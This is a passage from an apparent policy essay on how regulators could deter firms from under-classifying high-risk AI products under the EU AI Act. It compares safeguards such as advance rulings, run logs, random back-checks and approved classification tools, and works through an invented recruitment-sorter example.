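Pressure from regulators probably explains many of the disclosures. Toffel and Short summarise earlier studies, including one of their own, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for attention. In one letter, the EPA urged small steel mills to disclose violations before it increased inspections of their industry. Other research found that inspections had no link to disclosure and that large companies used the policy more than small ones. Firms may also have kept quiet about their worst violations. Toffel and Short cite Pfaff and Sanchirico, who suggest that the policy is a bad deal for firms with significant violations to report.

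The EPA rewards a firm for disclosing a violation that regulators have not found. The AI Act gives providers less reason to come forward, because a provider that made an honest mistake risks no fine by waiting for the authority to object. To encourage disclosure, an authority could announce that it will inspect recruitment software the following spring and promise leniency to any firm that reclassifies its product first.

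Customers can apply pressure too. Toffel and Short describe a study by Weil in which Los Angeles garment contractors monitored by the companies that bought their clothes had fewer and less serious minimum-wage violations. Similarly, the supermarket chain can refuse to sign a contract for the sorter until it has seen how the founders reached their classification.

### Seven possible safeguards

Authorities could also change the classification procedure itself. Seven safeguards come up often enough, or have a close enough precedent elsewhere, to be worth comparing:

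| Safeguard | What it changes | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance rulings | An official decides the class before the product goes on sale | The authority, and firms that have to wait |
| A high-risk default | Doubt counts against the lower class | Makers of harmless products |
| Published reasons | Rivals, customers and applicants can object | The provider, though the cost is small |
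| Logs of every run | An inspector can see rejected verdicts | The provider, mainly in lost privacy |
| Random back-checks | Every exempted product has some chance of inspection | The authority |
| Automated comparison with marketing | Inspectors see the most suspicious products first | The authority, mostly at the start |
| Approved tools tested on hidden cases | Lenient and inaccurate tools lose their approval | Vendors and whoever runs the tests |

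Customs law has a well-developed system of advance rulings. An importer can ask an EU customs authority for a Binding Tariff Information decision, which normally fixes a product's customs category for three years. The authority generally has 120 days to decide after accepting the application. The Union Customs Code also limits importers' ability to shop around for a favourable decision. An importer that already holds a decision can't apply for another on the same goods, and it can't ignore an unwelcome one, because since 2016 decisions have bound importers as well as the authorities.

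The decision covers only goods that match the description in it. If AI rulings worked the same way, the founders would gain little by getting one for a tool that "organises" applications and then selling a tool that ranks them. They could more easily avoid an unwelcome ruling by never asking for one, as firms in South Korea can. Making rulings compulsory would close this gap but would take a lot of staff. If 2,000 providers applied each year and each file took an official five days (both invented figures), the authority would need about 45 people for this work alone. Frequent software updates would raise that number.

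A *high-risk default* would require firms to choose the higher class whenever the answer was unclear. In Bunney's case, by contrast, doubt about the law excused the taxpayer. The default costs the authority little, but it could be expensive for firms. In appliedAI's sample, it would have raised the high-risk share from 18 to 58 per cent by adding every unclear case. A motivated firm could also escape the default by having no doubts or not recording them. An outside trigger, such as an assistant that returns "unclear", would be harder to avoid, although the founders could keep rewording their description until the assistant gave a definite answer.

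The Commission could make the Article 6(3) conditions clearer without a new law. According to its draft guidelines, it can amend them through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It could specify, for example, when extracting facts from a CV becomes an evaluation.

Publishing the reasons for a classification takes little extra work because the assessment already exists. A competitor who has seen the sorter demonstrated would recognise a false claim that it only files applications. But there is little evidence that publication makes assessments more truthful, and a firm could publish template language that would fit almost any product. It could also avoid the duty to publish by treating its system's use as unlisted.

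*Logs of every run* would let an inspector tell whether a favourable report came from the first attempt or the tenth. A firm could get round this by practising with an ordinary chatbot and entering only the finished description in the logged tool. If the firm also had to sign a statement listing every tool and description it had tried, the founders could still hide their practice runs, but only by lying explicitly. In the die-roll experiments, people were much less willing to lie explicitly than to turn a dial towards profit.

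Logging could also discourage honest firms from asking about doubtful points, if they expect an inspector to read every question. The EPA offers reduced penalties partly because firms may avoid auditing themselves if the results could be used against them. A log would therefore work better if regulators promised not to hold an early "high-risk" result against a firm that acts on it.

*Random back-checks* have the best experimental support, from the Gujarat factories, although the experiment tested them together with other changes. Article 80 allows authorities to check exempted AI products but doesn't specify how many. An inspector would first have to establish what the product does, for instance by running invented applications through the sorter and seeing whether they come back ranked. A provider could disable ranking in the inspector's account, much as Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with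 software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The inspector should therefore test the copy that the supermarket uses.

*Automated comparison with marketing* could help an authority choose which products to inspect. Software would compare each product's stated purpose in the EU register with the provider's website, brochures and videos, and flag contradictions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 exempted products are in the wrong class, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It would flag 160 misclassified products and 80 correctly classified ones, so inspecting the flagged products would find an error two-thirds of the time, compared with one-fifth for random inspections. These rates are invented, but Medicare's recovery audits also seem to have worked best where auditors had learned to recognise templates.

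A firm could respond by keeping its website vague and describing the ranking only in sales calls. It would lose some business, because a supermarket searching online for software that finds the best candidates might not find the product. It would be cheaper to have a language model rewrite the manual, brochure and register entry so that they are consistent. An authority that relied only on flagged contradictions would miss such a firm, which is a good reason to keep some inspections random.

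### Approved tools and automated compliance

The seventh safeguard, approving classification tools, is part of a more ambitious proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will increasingly do the work of complying with AI rules, such as testing models, monitoring incidents and writing reports for regulators. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheap compliance would make the dispute less severe.

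O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once software can do much of the compliance work. Their example is a law that restricts the export of AI models that could help people without advanced training to engineer pathogens. It would take effect only after an official had found a tool that could determine which models the law covered. As an illustrative standard, the tool's false positive and false negative rates could each be no more than 1 per cent, and each evaluation could cost no more than USD 10,000. Waiting for such a tool would protect small firms from high costs, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models might arrive first.

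To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 per cent of high-risk systems, an authority would have to test it on about 300 hidden high-risk cases and find no misses. A tool that misses 1 per cent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting n independent cases right, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. The authority would also have to replace the cases regularly, because vendors could learn from repeated attempts. It could test for result shopping by including several descriptions of the same product, some of them flattering.

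Firms that properly used an approved tool might receive favourable treatment, such as fewer inspections or a presumption that they had complied. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this treatment to a firm that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information. They also discuss regulators' own AI systems, which could answer a firm's questions almost immediately and keep its business information from human officials unless a dispute arose. This confidentiality would encourage honest firms to ask, but it would also let others try different descriptions of their systems with little risk.

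The proposal would probably do most to encourage honest classification by lowering the cost of compliance. In the earlier break-even formula, C / (F + C), if the loss when caught, F, stays at EUR 3 million and the compliance cost, C, falls from EUR 200,000 to EUR 20,000, the chance of detection needed for deterrence falls from 6.25 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Fisman and Wei's customs data also showed little evasion where tariffs were low.

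It is unclear how far C could fall. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to reduce compliance costs almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain, because some rules require human work or a fixed waiting period. The high-risk duties include human oversight, so the founders would still have work to do even if software wrote all their documents. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the 2026 amendment, the AI Office must develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to help deployers with a small part of the paperwork, their fundamental rights impact assessments. This will help only with systems already classified as high-risk.

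The proposal's main weakness is that an accurate tool can still be given false information. In O'Keefe and Frazier's example, the software can test a model to see what it can do, whereas a classification tool has to rely on the founders to say what the sorter is for. A tool that misclassifies only 1 per cent of truthfully described products could still misclassify most of those described misleadingly.

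Denying protection to firms that give the tool misleading information doesn't solve this, because someone first has to catch them. That becomes less likely if using the tool also earns a firm fewer inspections. LawAI's shorter account, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, concedes that regulated firms "commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data" and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. The EPA results suggest that lighter inspection should depend on a firm's record, not just on which software it used.

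O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that someone trying to build a dangerous model could use the automated evaluation as a training signal, adjusting the model after each result. A provider could misuse an approved classification tool in much the same way, by having a language model write hundreds of descriptions of the sorter, submitting each one, and keeping the most accurate-sounding description that received a "not high-risk" verdict. An approved tool would need to log attempts and limit their number, or its approval would make the chosen verdict more persuasive than it should be.

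### Three safeguards and the application sorter

Suppose the founders register their sorter as a preparatory tool that "organises applications for review", although it ranks candidates. In their brochure, they still promise recruiters that they will see the right people first. The authority uses software to compare the registration with the brochure, inspects a sample of the products the software flags, and can order the provider to produce a log of every classification attempt.

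With invented numbers, say that the software has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the contradiction and that the authority inspects half of the products it flags. The inspector runs test applications through the supermarket's copy and finds a ranked list. The log shows that the founders first wrote "ranks applicants by fit" and received a "high-risk" verdict. With this evidence, the authority has a 90 per cent chance of overturning the classification. The total chance of detection is

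0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

or 36 per cent. This is far above the 6.25 per cent break-even for a firm that would lose EUR 3 million. But if the founders would face only their maximum fine of EUR 60,000 and keep all their customers, the break-even is 77 per cent, and underclassifying would still save them about EUR 106,000 on average.

A 36 per cent chance of detection would deter the founders only if they expected to lose about EUR 356,000 if caught, and nearly EUR 300,000 of that would have to come from lost business. The authority could make such a loss more likely by telling the supermarket when it overturns a classification. The supermarket could increase the loss with a contract that lets it cancel and recover its costs if the founders withheld an unfavourable verdict.

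Cheaper compliance could have the same effect without a larger penalty. If software cut the founders' compliance cost from EUR 200,000 to below about EUR 34,000, honest classification would be the cheaper choice, given a 36 per cent chance of detection and the EUR 60,000 fine.

These calculations assume that the founders know their product is high-risk. If they really believe that ranking is "preparatory", they will estimate their chance of being overruled at much less than 36 per cent, and a bigger penalty may not change their minds. The comparison with their marketing could still help if they saw it before filing. An assistant could show them the brochure's promise beside their proposed register entry and prompt them to explain the difference, which would confront them with a fact they had avoided considering.
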